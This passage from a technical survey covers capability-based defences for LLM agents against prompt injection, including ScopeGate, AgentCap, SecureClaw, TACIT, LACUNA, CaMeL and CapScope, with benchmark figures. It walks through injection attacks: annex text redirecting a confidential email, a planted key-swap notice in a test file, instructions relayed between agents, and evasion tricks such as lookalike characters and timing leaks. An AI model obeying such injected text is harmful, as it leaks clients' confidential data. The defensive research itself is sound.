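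A model can therefore use a capability that the harness holds for it, but it may use the wrong one. The capability version of Hardy's compiler receives its two references separately, and its code fixes what each is for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that a model's prompt has no unforgeable mark of where each passage came from. Injected text can influence which entry the model picks from the table, though it can't add one.

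Suppose the lawyer asks the agent to send the summary to her client at `ana@harbour.example`, and to tell the other side's solicitor, at `ben@quay.example`, that the lease has arrived. The annex could contain an instruction to send the summary to a stranger at `collect@drop.example`, or to Ben. Sending it to Ben is harder to stop because the agent has a good reason to write to him.

### What common toolkits check

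Common toolkits don't stop even the email to the stranger. In the audit of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit, Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public code and traced what happens between the model's output and the tool:

| Toolkit | Default checks | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool is on the agent's list, and the arguments usually have the right form | Any well-formed value; callbacks can observe a call but don't reliably block it |
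| LlamaIndex | The tool is on the agent's list | Whatever arguments the model supplies |
| Stripe's toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the account key covers it | Any amount, customer or redirect address within those limits |

Exposing a tool determines what kind of action an agent can take. Authorising a call is a separate step that determines whether the agent may take a specific action, with specific values, for a specific user. LangChain's default code skipped that step when it ran the call that redirected a merchant's payouts.

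Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with a list that the operator wrote in advance. Injected text can change the account in the call but not the accounts on the list. ScopeGate also limits payments and refuses calls that could take effect twice. It blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it. An early version had accepted a payment of "NaN" ("not a number") because its check against the payment limit didn't reject that value. An attacking model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked them all. These are small tests by the tool's author. The audit covers default settings and public code, so it doesn't show what Stripe's remote servers check.

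### A table in the harness

ScopeGate is a simple example of a table that the harness keeps and checks at every call. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a more detailed one, in which each entry records who holds the capability, what it allows, which capability it came from, how many more times holders may delegate it, and whether anyone has revoked it.

For the lawyer's email, the model writes:

```
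send_email(to="ana@harbour.example", body="The lease runs for...")
```

The harness checks its table for an entry that lets this agent write to Ana. The table has no entry for the stranger, so a call with that address fails. It does have one for Ben, so a table that listed only addresses would let the agent send him the summary. *DelegateGuard* also checks the purpose of the call and a label on the data, so the harness could refuse to send confidential material to Ben, provided it had labelled the summary correctly.

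### Handles that work in one session

A handle is a meaningless string that stands for something in trusted storage. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses handles to keep sensitive documents away from the model. When a tool reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the text and gives the model a short description and a handle, such as `INV_42`, though real handles are long and unpredictable. The gateway also records who may use each handle, in which session, until when, and to which outside destinations the document may go. An attacker who copies a handle into another session cannot use it.

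To send the invoice, the model proposes a call with the handle and the recipient's address. A policy engine approves or rejects the exact combination of caller, session, recipient and document version. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, checks the approval before it fetches the document. If the recipient changes after the policy engine approves the call, the approval no longer matches.

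This design represents the document as a reference but the recipient still as a string. If the list of destinations on a finished summary's handle contains only Ana, the executor won't send that document to Ben or anyone else. But someone has to write the summary first, and the gateway's descriptions include at most eight fields or items per container and cut text off at 512 characters. That's enough to route an invoice but not to summarise a lease. If the gateway releases the full lease, the model can copy its contents into an email without using the handle.

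With GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, which tests agents against injected instructions, from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. *CapSeal* (2026) applies a similar idea to passwords and keys by giving the agent a session-bound capability to use a credential without seeing it.

### Signed tokens and macaroons

A signed token lists rights in plain text and includes a code that a tool can check. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are signed tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses them for groups of agents. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

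A macaroon for the lawyer's email could start from a secret that only the issuer knows:

```
sig0 = HMAC(root_secret, "request=123")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "action=send")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "to=ana@harbour.example")
```

The finished token contains the three pieces of text and `sig2`. Its holder can add another restriction by using `sig2` as the next key. To remove the restriction to Ana, the holder would need `sig1`, which isn't in the token and can't be recovered from `sig2`. The issuer checks a token by repeating the calculation from the root secret. Every restriction must hold, so adding one can never widen the access the token grants.

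An agent can't narrow the permissions of more common tokens itself. A JSON Web Token (JWT), for example, can't change once its issuer has signed it, so an agent that delegates a small job has to pass on the whole token or ask the issuer for a narrower one. Veski and colleagues measured narrowing a macaroon as about 30 times faster than asking the issuer for a narrower token. Like macaroons, public-key designs such as Biscuit allow narrowing without the issuer. They also let a tool check tokens without sharing a secret, but they need more computation.

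A token can still leak if the model can read it, because injected text can induce the model to post it somewhere. Anyone who copies a plain macaroon can use it. The harness should therefore keep tokens out of the prompt, or the issuer should tie each token to one agent and session.

Something must also decide which token goes with each call. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) starts from the usual definition of a capability, yet its sample call has a `path` in one field and a `capabilityId` in another, and the server checks that they agree. Miller and colleagues call this arrangement capabilities as keys, because the caller chooses the resource and the token separately. The caller does at least have to choose the token. If a harness holds tokens for both Ana and Ben and automatically attaches whichever one fits the address, the address alone is again enough to authorize the call,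 and the summary can go to Ben.

### Variables in a program

The model can also write a short program, in which variables stand for objects that the launcher has supplied:

```
text = summarise(lease)
client.send(text)
solicitor.send("We have received the lease.")
```

The model still produces only text, but the programming language connects each name in that text to an object, as E's loader does. `client` can send only to Ana. The program has no variable for the stranger, and if the language has no ambient authority, writing the stranger's address in the program doesn't let it send to the stranger.

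In Ben's case, if the model writes the whole program from the lawyer's request before anything reads the lease, and `summarise` has no tools of its own, the annex can change what `text` contains but not where it goes. If the model reads the lease first, it might write `solicitor.send(text)`, which is a valid program. CaMeL, a system for web and email agents mentioned in *Authority Is Not a String*, separates control from data for this reason.

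| Design | Who designates the recipient | Who holds the authority | What the model sees | Summary to the stranger | Summary to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table in the harness | The model, by address | The harness | Tool names and addresses | Blocked | Allowed, unless entries also restrict the data |
| Session handles, as in SecureClaw | The model, by address | The gateway and executor | Handles, short descriptions and addresses | Blocked if the policy lists recipients | Blocked for a stored document that may go only to Ana |
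| Signed tokens | The model, by address | Whoever has the token, preferably the harness | Addresses, and in weaker designs the token | Blocked | Allowed if the harness picks the token to fit the address |
| Program variables | The model's code, by variable | The running program | Variable names | Impossible to express | Blocked if the model wrote the code before reading the lease |

### AgentCap's token and its check on arguments

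AgentCap combines signed tokens with a check on where the model got an argument. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place a wrapper between the agent and its MCP tools. For each proposed call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a short-lived token, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. The token has thirteen fields, which for the lawyer's email might contain:

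| Fields | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | `t-481` |
| Agent and session | The lawyer's agent, in this session |
| Action and resource | Write, to `email/outgoing` |
| Declared intent | `send_summary` |
| Trust score when issued | 0.8 |
| Times of issue and expiry | 10:00:00 and 10:00:30 |
| Number of calls allowed | 1 |
| Rights the agent must already have | Reading the lease |
| Rights it may not hold at the same time | Changing client records |
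| Reference to the audit log | `log-9127` |

The declared intent only ties the token to a purpose the operator has approved for that tool. It is not evidence of good faith, because the model supplies it.

None of the thirteen fields names the email's recipient. Before issuing the token, the policy engine checks which sources contain the recipient's address. The operator marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as retrieved documents. AgentCap rejects a protected argument if it appears only in untrusted sources. It would accept Ana's address, which is in the lawyer's request, and reject the stranger's, which is only in the annex. It would also reject Ana's address if the lawyer had written "send it to the tenant's address in the lease". The check wouldn't stop the summary from going to Ben, because his address is in the request too.

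Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar test suite. Utility here is the share of the user's original tasks that the agent completed despite the attack:

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
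| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4, and on InjecAgent by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only had to produce a misleading answer, so there was no tool call to check. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

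On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy for each task. AgentCap completed 78.4% of tasks without an attack and 74.9% under attack, compared with 68.0% and 59.6% for Progent. Part of the gap is probably because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks. They did freeze the policies before testing and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

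AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call, and with the default settings, an agent loses all its rights after three refusals in a row. An attacker who can't get the summary could still stop the lawyer's work by using the annex to provoke three such refusals.

### A runtime built around capabilities

AgentCap adds checks to an existing agent, while *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a whole runtime organised around them, for agents that write new tools, load new skills and start other agents while they work. In many systems, an agent that gains a tool also gains the right to do whatever the tool can do, but in Agent libOS a new tool doesn't give the agent new rights. An agent can write itself a `send_everywhere` tool, but the tool fails when it tries to reach an address that the agent didn't already have the right to use. The main rights that an agent gets automatically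 are to objects it creates, much like parenthood in E.

An operation goes ahead only if it passes every one of these checks:

- The agent's process is still running.
- One of its capabilities covers the operation and the resource.
- The operation is within the limit set for the current task, if there is one.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- It goes through one of the runtime's own functions for touching resources.

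A person's approval can't substitute for a missing capability, which matters if injected text persuades the model to ask the lawyer for permission and she approves the request too quickly.

The runtime separately checks where information goes. It labels data by sensitivity and source, and the operator keeps a register of the labels each sink may receive. If the lease is confidential and Ben's address isn't cleared for confidential material, the runtime blocks the summary even though the agent is allowed to write to Ben. The lawyer can make an exception for one exact message to one recipient, and it works only once.

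In Zhang's main evaluation, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. Twelve runs of longer workflows with a real model were also safe and successful. These tests are too few to establish much about how it would withstand a determined attacker. The trusted computing base is also large, since it includes the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database and the host operating system. A local MCP tool program runs as native code under the host's account, and the runtime checks calls to it but doesn't confine it.

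### Reference monitors under another name

A capability researcher might object that most of these systems aren't capability systems but reference monitors, which compare each request with a policy before allowing it. *Authority Is Not a String* concedes this about its own design, because the model still names resources by strings and a table determines what is allowed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use "capability" for a set of limits derived from the user's request, which their system checks before each call. In Agent libOS, a capability can even have the effect "deny", which makes sense for an entry in an access table but not for a reference, since a reference can't be a prohibition.

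The objection seems right, and it matters beyond terminology. Habitat Chronicles quotes Hardy's advice: "don't separate designation from authority". A system that separates them has to compare names, which can mislead. Many of the 48 attempts against ScopeGate used capital letters, invisible characters or lookalike letters from other alphabets. These tricks are useless against a tool that holds a reference to one account and takes no account number.

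Programmers also lose the ability to build new controls from old ones. In E, the name checker and the write-once wrapper each take a few lines of code, and other objects can use them like any other reference. Miller and colleagues call this composability. A table can hold only the restrictions its designers provided fields for, so a rule such as "one summary, then nothing" needs a suitable field or a change to the monitor.

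The reviewer can also no longer skip the tool's code, as she could in the E version. A monitor at the tool boundary limits what the model can request, but the tool behind it may still run with all the user's rights, so someone has to read its code or confine it by other means, such as WASI. The monitor's guarantee also depends on complete mediation and on every comparison being correct. For instance, the tested configuration of PACE could restore calls that one of its checks had blocked, so it didn't carry the full guarantee that Li and colleagues proved for a stricter version.

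Less is lost for the model's own choices, because a monitor can still give each agent separate rights, narrow or revoke them, and refuse everything else. It can also check the data in a call, which is how Agent libOS would keep the summary from Ben. Plain references to both recipients wouldn't keep it from him if the model had already read the annex.

If the recipients are known in advance, a harness can restore the link between designation and authority without a new language. It can replace `send_email(to, body)` with two tools, `send_to_client(body)` and `send_to_solicitor(body)`, each holding one address. The model then doesn't supply an address, so the harness doesn't have to check one. Ben's case still needs a check on the data, and this approach doesn't work for an agent that has to find out whom to write to while it works.

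## What can be guaranteed when the agent writes code in a capability-safe language?

Giving each recipient a separate tool doesn't stop the agent from putting the lawyer's confidential summary into its message to Ben. A compiler can prevent this if the agent writes its actions as a program in a language that tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system of this kind in which agents write short programs in Scala 3.

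TACIT runs as an MCP server, so an existing agent such as Claude Code can connect to it without changes. The agent sends a snippet of Scala as the argument of a tool call, and the compiler checks the whole snippet before any of it runs. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and can try again. Code that passes can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

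### Capabilities in types

A type normally describes what kind of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala's capture checking, which is still experimental, adds a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value can use. Suppose `out` is a capability for the summary file. Three functions that turn text into text could have these types:

| Type | Capabilities the function can use |
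|---|---|
| `String -> String` | None |
| `String ->{out} String` | At most `out` |
| `String => String` | Any |

Scala's compiler works out a function's capture set from its code, so a caller can demand a function that holds no references. In E, an object keeps its references private, so a caller who receives a function can't tell which references it holds.

This also lets TACIT relax one of E's rules. E forbids global capabilities because any code could use them. In Scala, a function that writes to the global console has the console in its capture set, so the type checker rejects it where a function without capabilities is required.

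### Why a file handle can't leave its block

TACIT's library lends out a folder for the length of one block of code. This snippet tries to keep access for longer:

```
val late = requestFileSystem("/contracts"): fs =>
    () => fs.access("lease.txt").read()
late()
```

`requestFileSystem` passes the block a capability for the folder, named `fs`, and cancels it when the block ends. The block returns a function of type `() ->{fs} String` that would read the lease later. The compiler rejects the snippet because `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so the type of the block's result can't refer to it. It would also reject code that tried to get a file handle out of the block in a list or an outside variable, and in one test run it stopped an agent from returning a list of handles.

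A caretaker would also make the late read fail, but only when the program attempted it, whereas here the program never starts. The block may still return the text of the lease, because text holds no capability.

### The wrapper for classified data

For files in folders marked as classified, the library returns the text inside a wrapper. The agent has no method for taking the text out, but can apply a function to it:

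```
class Classified[T]:
    def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]

lease.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
lease.map(text => out.write(text))    // rejected: uses out
lease.map(text => println(text))      // rejected: uses the console
```

The plain arrow in `f: T -> U` means that `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set. Such a function can compute with the lease but can't write it to a file, print it or send it anywhere. `map` puts the function's result in a new wrapper. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, because the rest of the program may still write files and use the network.

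The wrapper works only if `map` restricts the functions it accepts. Otherwise, a snippet could open a network connection and then pass in a function that already held the connection. In the test runs, an agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`, and the compiler rejected the code.

The secret could leak in two other ways. A function could deliberately raise an error with the secret in its message, so the runtime catches errors and hides their contents from the agent. The snippet could also print the wrapper, but then the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the lawyer's terminal displays the text.

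### A second model for the secret text

A fixed function can count the words in a lease, but summarising it takes a language model. TACIT therefore uses two. The main model, which usually runs in the cloud, plans the work and writes the code without seeing classified text. A second, trusted model reads the text but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023. In TACIT, the types enforce the separation:

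```
requestFileSystem("/contracts"): fs =>
    val lease = fs.access("lease.txt").readClassified()
    val summary = chat("Summarise this lease", lease)
    fs.access("lease-summary.md").writeClassified(summary)
```

`chat` sends the lease to the trusted model and wraps the reply. The lease's annex can still distort the summary, but nothing in the snippet can send the summary to Ben, because the email function accepts only plain text and `summary` is wrapped.

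The same rule stops the snippet from emailing the summary to Ana. To allow this email, the harness needs a trusted function that accepts wrapped text and sends it only to her, which amounts to declassification. Odersky and colleagues describe a `reveal` method that requires a capability the agent lacks, and leave finer checks on declassification to future work.

### What the guarantee depends on

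Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language and its libraries:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability safety | Code can't forge a capability or conceal that it uses one | A type cast that erases a capture set |
| Capability completeness | Every effect that matters for safety needs a capability, unless the runtime can contain it | A library function that writes to disk without one |
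| Local purity | A type can demand that a computation use only certain capabilities, or none | A `map` that accepts any function |

Ordinary Scala lacks the first two. The compiler therefore checks agents' code in "safe mode", which forbids unchecked casts, reflection and calls to library code that nobody has marked as safe. Joe-E removes many of the same features from Java. As with taming in Joe-E, a person has to decide which library code is safe. A programmer who marks a module as safe by mistake creates a security hole that the compiler won't report.

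The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and the trusted model, if there is one. The main model is outside it, and the guarantee should hold even if an attacker controls that model. Machine-checked proofs exist for the basic system of capture types, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole ensures capability safety and local purity. TACIT's guarantee is therefore less well supported than the theorems about seL4's code.

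### Does the wrapper stop leaks?

Odersky and colleagues built their own benchmark to test whether any classified text appeared in the agent's output. The agent worked on a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran each of 12 ordinary tasks, some involving secret files, with 10 different injected instructions. In another 11 tasks, a malicious user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with authority. Each model went through 131 trials with the wrapper and 131 without it.

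| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with wrapper | Sonnet, without | MiniMax M2.5, with wrapper | MiniMax, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed under attack | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet resisted all 120 injections and leaked secrets only to two malicious users. MiniMax leaked secrets in 3 injection trials and in 8 of the 11 malicious tasks. Most of the wrapper's measured benefit therefore came from blocking hostile users, whom many prompt-injection benchmarks leave out. The injections were too weak to show much about how a strong model behaves without the wrapper.

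Sonnet's higher completion rate with the wrapper may be an artifact of the set-up. Without the wrapper, Sonnet more often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

### What typed code costs the agent

Scala with capture checking is rare in the text that models learn from, so agents might have been bad at writing it. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, they did slightly better with typed code than with ordinary tool calls:

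| Model and test | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

In the last row, a test of 300 real software bugs, the typed version solved about five fewer. Odersky and colleagues suggest that general programming relies more on shell habits that are awkward to express through the library.

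On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those snippets averaged between 1.06 and 1.39 retries. Checking a snippet takes less than a second. Someone also has to write the library, which is about 1,000 lines, and a few hundred lines of typed descriptions for each set of tools.

### LACUNA and the variables in scope

TACIT's standard library lets a snippet name the folder it wants to open, so the agent's authority depends on what the library will grant. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, from the same laboratory, tie authority to the place in a program where the model is called upon. A programmer leaves a gap in ordinary Scala code:

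```
val summary: String = agent("Summarise the lease")
```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had written it there. The code must produce a `String`, the type of `summary`, and it can use only the variables in scope at that line. When capture checking and safe mode are on, those variables are the agent's permission set. A programmer can put a file handle in scope for one call and a network connection in scope for the next, so that neither piece of code has both. E's loader works similarly, but LACUNA sets the limits again at each call.

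The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. Python would do the subtraction before the mistake came to light. LACUNA runs neither line, and the balance stays at 100. (Code that passes the check can still fail halfway for other reasons.)

LACUNA also makes the classified wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the main model has to write the function for `map` before any model has read the text. In LACUNA, that function can contain another gap, which a trusted local model fills after reading the lease. This new code must also be pure, so it can adapt to the contents but cannot leak them.

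On τ²-bench, LACUNA with DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks. Zhao and colleagues' table lists 90.0% for ordinary tool calling with the same model, although they call the two on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's snippets in the retail domain and 89% of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's snippets in the telecom domain. TACIT slightly outscored ordinary tool calling on the same benchmark, but with different models and set-ups, so it isn't clear how much of LACUNA's shortfall comes from its design.

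An earlier paper, *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024), outlined Bastion, an "operating system" for agents based on F*, a language in which programs can carry proofs. An agent would express its commands in a type that has only approved operations, such as reading files in listed folders. A second AI would look at the task and propose folders to remove from the list. Because the policy only subtracts these folders, a mistake by the second AI could remove access but never add it. The design also required proofs that the approved operations respect their limits. The paper was a research plan, with no finished system or experiments.

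### CaMeL's labels on data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is probably the best-known attempt to bring capabilities to agents, though it uses the word differently. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
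3. Where the plan needs to understand untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value such as an address or a summary.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

For the lawyer's request, the plan might be:

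```
lease = read_file("lease.txt")
text = query_ai_assistant(f"Summarise: {lease}", str)
send_email("ana@harbour.example", text)
send_email("ben@quay.example", "We have received the lease.")
```

The privileged model finishes this plan before anything reads the annex, which can therefore change only the value of `text`.

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but a label isn't a reference to anything and doesn't give its holder the right to act. The interpreter has access to all the tools, and the policies determine which calls it makes. In the terms used here, CaMeL is a reference monitor that tracks the flow of information. Labels have one advantage over TACIT's wrapper, which is that a policy can use them to distinguish between recipients. If the lease's label lists the lawyer and Ana as readers, a policy can allow the summary to go to Ana but not to Ben. TACIT's wrapper blocks both until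 someone writes a trusted function for Ana.

Odersky and colleagues identify drawbacks to tracking labels as a program runs. CaMeL's Python has no user-defined or recursive functions, because allowing them would make the flow of data much harder to follow. A value also loses its label if it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids that loss for classified data, which never reaches the main model unwrapped.

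### Three systems on AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues, and then Zhao and colleagues, ran AgentDojo's tasks and attacks on their own systems and took CaMeL's results from its original paper. The domain columns give the share of trials in which the agent completed the user's task, and the "All" column weights them by the number of trials:

| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | All | Successful attacks, of 949 |
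|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 45% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 52% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 57% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 76% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 56% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 59% | 1 |

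Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's, which is fair with Gemini. With o4-mini-high, however, CaMeL completed far more of the tasks, mainly in the workspace domain.

The benchmark recorded one successful attack against TACIT. The user wanted to book a hotel, and a planted review recommended a different one. The agent booked the right hotel, and the attack counted as a success only because the agent quoted the reviews, which mentioned the other hotel.

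TACIT's low attack rate here may support the two-model design much more than it supports capture checking. In this version of AgentDojo, the functions that read emails, web pages and reviews return wrapped text, which keeps the injected instructions away from the main model. But the prompt includes a warning that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that the rule against effects didn't cover AgentDojo's tools.

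CaMeL has also remained effective with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it on five models with both AgentDojo's fixed attacks and newly generated ones. For every model, under 7% of each kind succeeded. With no defence, 50.4% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, a plan that omits the approval could run a long investigation and then fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search every path through it before the plan runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes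 rejects a safe plan.

Planning everything in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes plans with branches for what the screen might show. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo plans, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. An attacker still can't add steps, but can mislead the model that reads the screen and so affect which planned branch the agent follows.

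CaMeL's guarantee also does not carry over when agents call one another, even if each agent runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents and a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent asked the second for the applicant data, which contained an injected instruction, and put a summary of the data into a message to the third. The third agent received this message as its user request, so its privileged model treated the injection as a trusted instruction and wrote a plan that also emailed the data to the attacker.

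Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output, and everything else travels as variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The labels travel with the variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
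|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They switched off all policies on labels, so these figures measure only the effect of separating plans from data. The benchmark's attacks rarely work on the strongest models, so any defence can help only a little there, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to a model might still work.

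The separation makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

### What an accepted program can still do

Capture checking doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A function inside `map` can't send the lease anywhere, but it can run for a long time if the rent is above a certain figure and finish at once if it isn't. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak one bit. A hostile main model that could time its own tool calls might repeat this to extract a secret one bit at a time, though the leak would be slow and look odd in a log.

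External commands are a larger gap. A program that the snippet starts runs outside Scala, so the compiler can't check what it does, and the only guarantee left is that the command is on a permitted list.

Type checking also doesn't ensure that an action is correct. If the agent may write to `lease.md`, the compiler will accept code that fills it with a wrong summary. LACUNA's seven failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro show that this matters for security too. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler won't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs, and that protection is only as tight as the scope the programmer chose. Swasey and colleagues' robust safety has the same limit, since it protects only the rules someone has written down.

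The trusted model may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. The lawyer needs a model that she is willing to show every contract, that keeps nothing between requests, and that is good enough to summarise a lease. If she runs it on her own computer, it will probably be weaker than the main model. The trusted model also reads the annex directly, so an injected instruction can still make it leave out the penalty clause. The main model receives only `Classified(****)` and can't detect the omission, so the lawyer has to check the summary herself.

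## How is authority narrowed when agents delegate, and removed when a subtask ends?

LACUNA sets permissions separately for each piece of generated code. Agents that make ordinary tool calls can get a similar separation by dividing a task among sub-agents, each with its own conversation and permissions. The lawyer's main agent could have one sub-agent read the lease and another send the email. This helps only if each sub-agent has less authority than the main agent. Surapani and colleagues warn that agents often delegate without explicitly narrowing authority, so an agent asked only for a summary may also be able to change files.

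### CapScope's three rules

*Authority Is Not a String*, by Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, presents CapScope, which gives each sub-agent of a programming agent its own set of capabilities. The harness stores these sets where the models can't change them. Each capability permits one kind of effect (reading files, writing files or running commands) within a stated scope, such as every file under `src/` or every command that starts with `pytest`. Three rules, called mint, derive and invoke, govern the sets.

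Trusted code sets a limit on authority for the whole task at minting, before any agent reads a file or runs a command. It bases the limit on a proposal from a model that sees only the user's request and the project's file names. Text that an agent reads later can't raise the limit.

Derivation happens when an agent delegates. The agent requests a set C′ of capabilities for the sub-agent, and the harness compares them with a limit D. For the orchestrator, the agent in charge, D is the task ceiling. For any other agent, D is its own set. The sub-agent receives

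C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ≼ c for some c ∈ D}

where c′ ≼ c means that both capabilities permit the same kind of effect and c permits everything that c′ does. The harness drops any request that doesn't fit.

Under the invoke rule, the harness runs a tool call only if a capability in the calling agent's own set covers it.

Suppose a developer asks for a repair to a login module whose tests are failing. The orchestrator has one sub-agent, the runner, run the tests, and another, the patcher, edit the code:

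```
task ceiling:  read project/**   write src/**   run pytest, mypy src/
runner:        read tests/**     no writing     run pytest
```

An attacker has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice. The notice contains a new signing key and instructions to put it in `src/auth/keys.py`, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't block this edit, because the file is ordinary source code. A single policy for the whole task wouldn't block it either, because the repair requires writing to `src/`. Under CapScope, the runner reads the notice but has no write capability, so its attempt to edit the file fails.

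The orchestrator can have only read access for its own calls and still grant write access to the patcher. It can pass on this write access but not use it, and it chooses which agent receives it.

### The 300 test runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put an injected instruction in one of five places: the project's README, a source comment, a skill file, the tests' output, or `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads automatically. The instruction asked for something plausible but unnecessary, such as running a utility in the project. They ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four conditions, using the same model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, and the same division of work among agents throughout.

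| Condition | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
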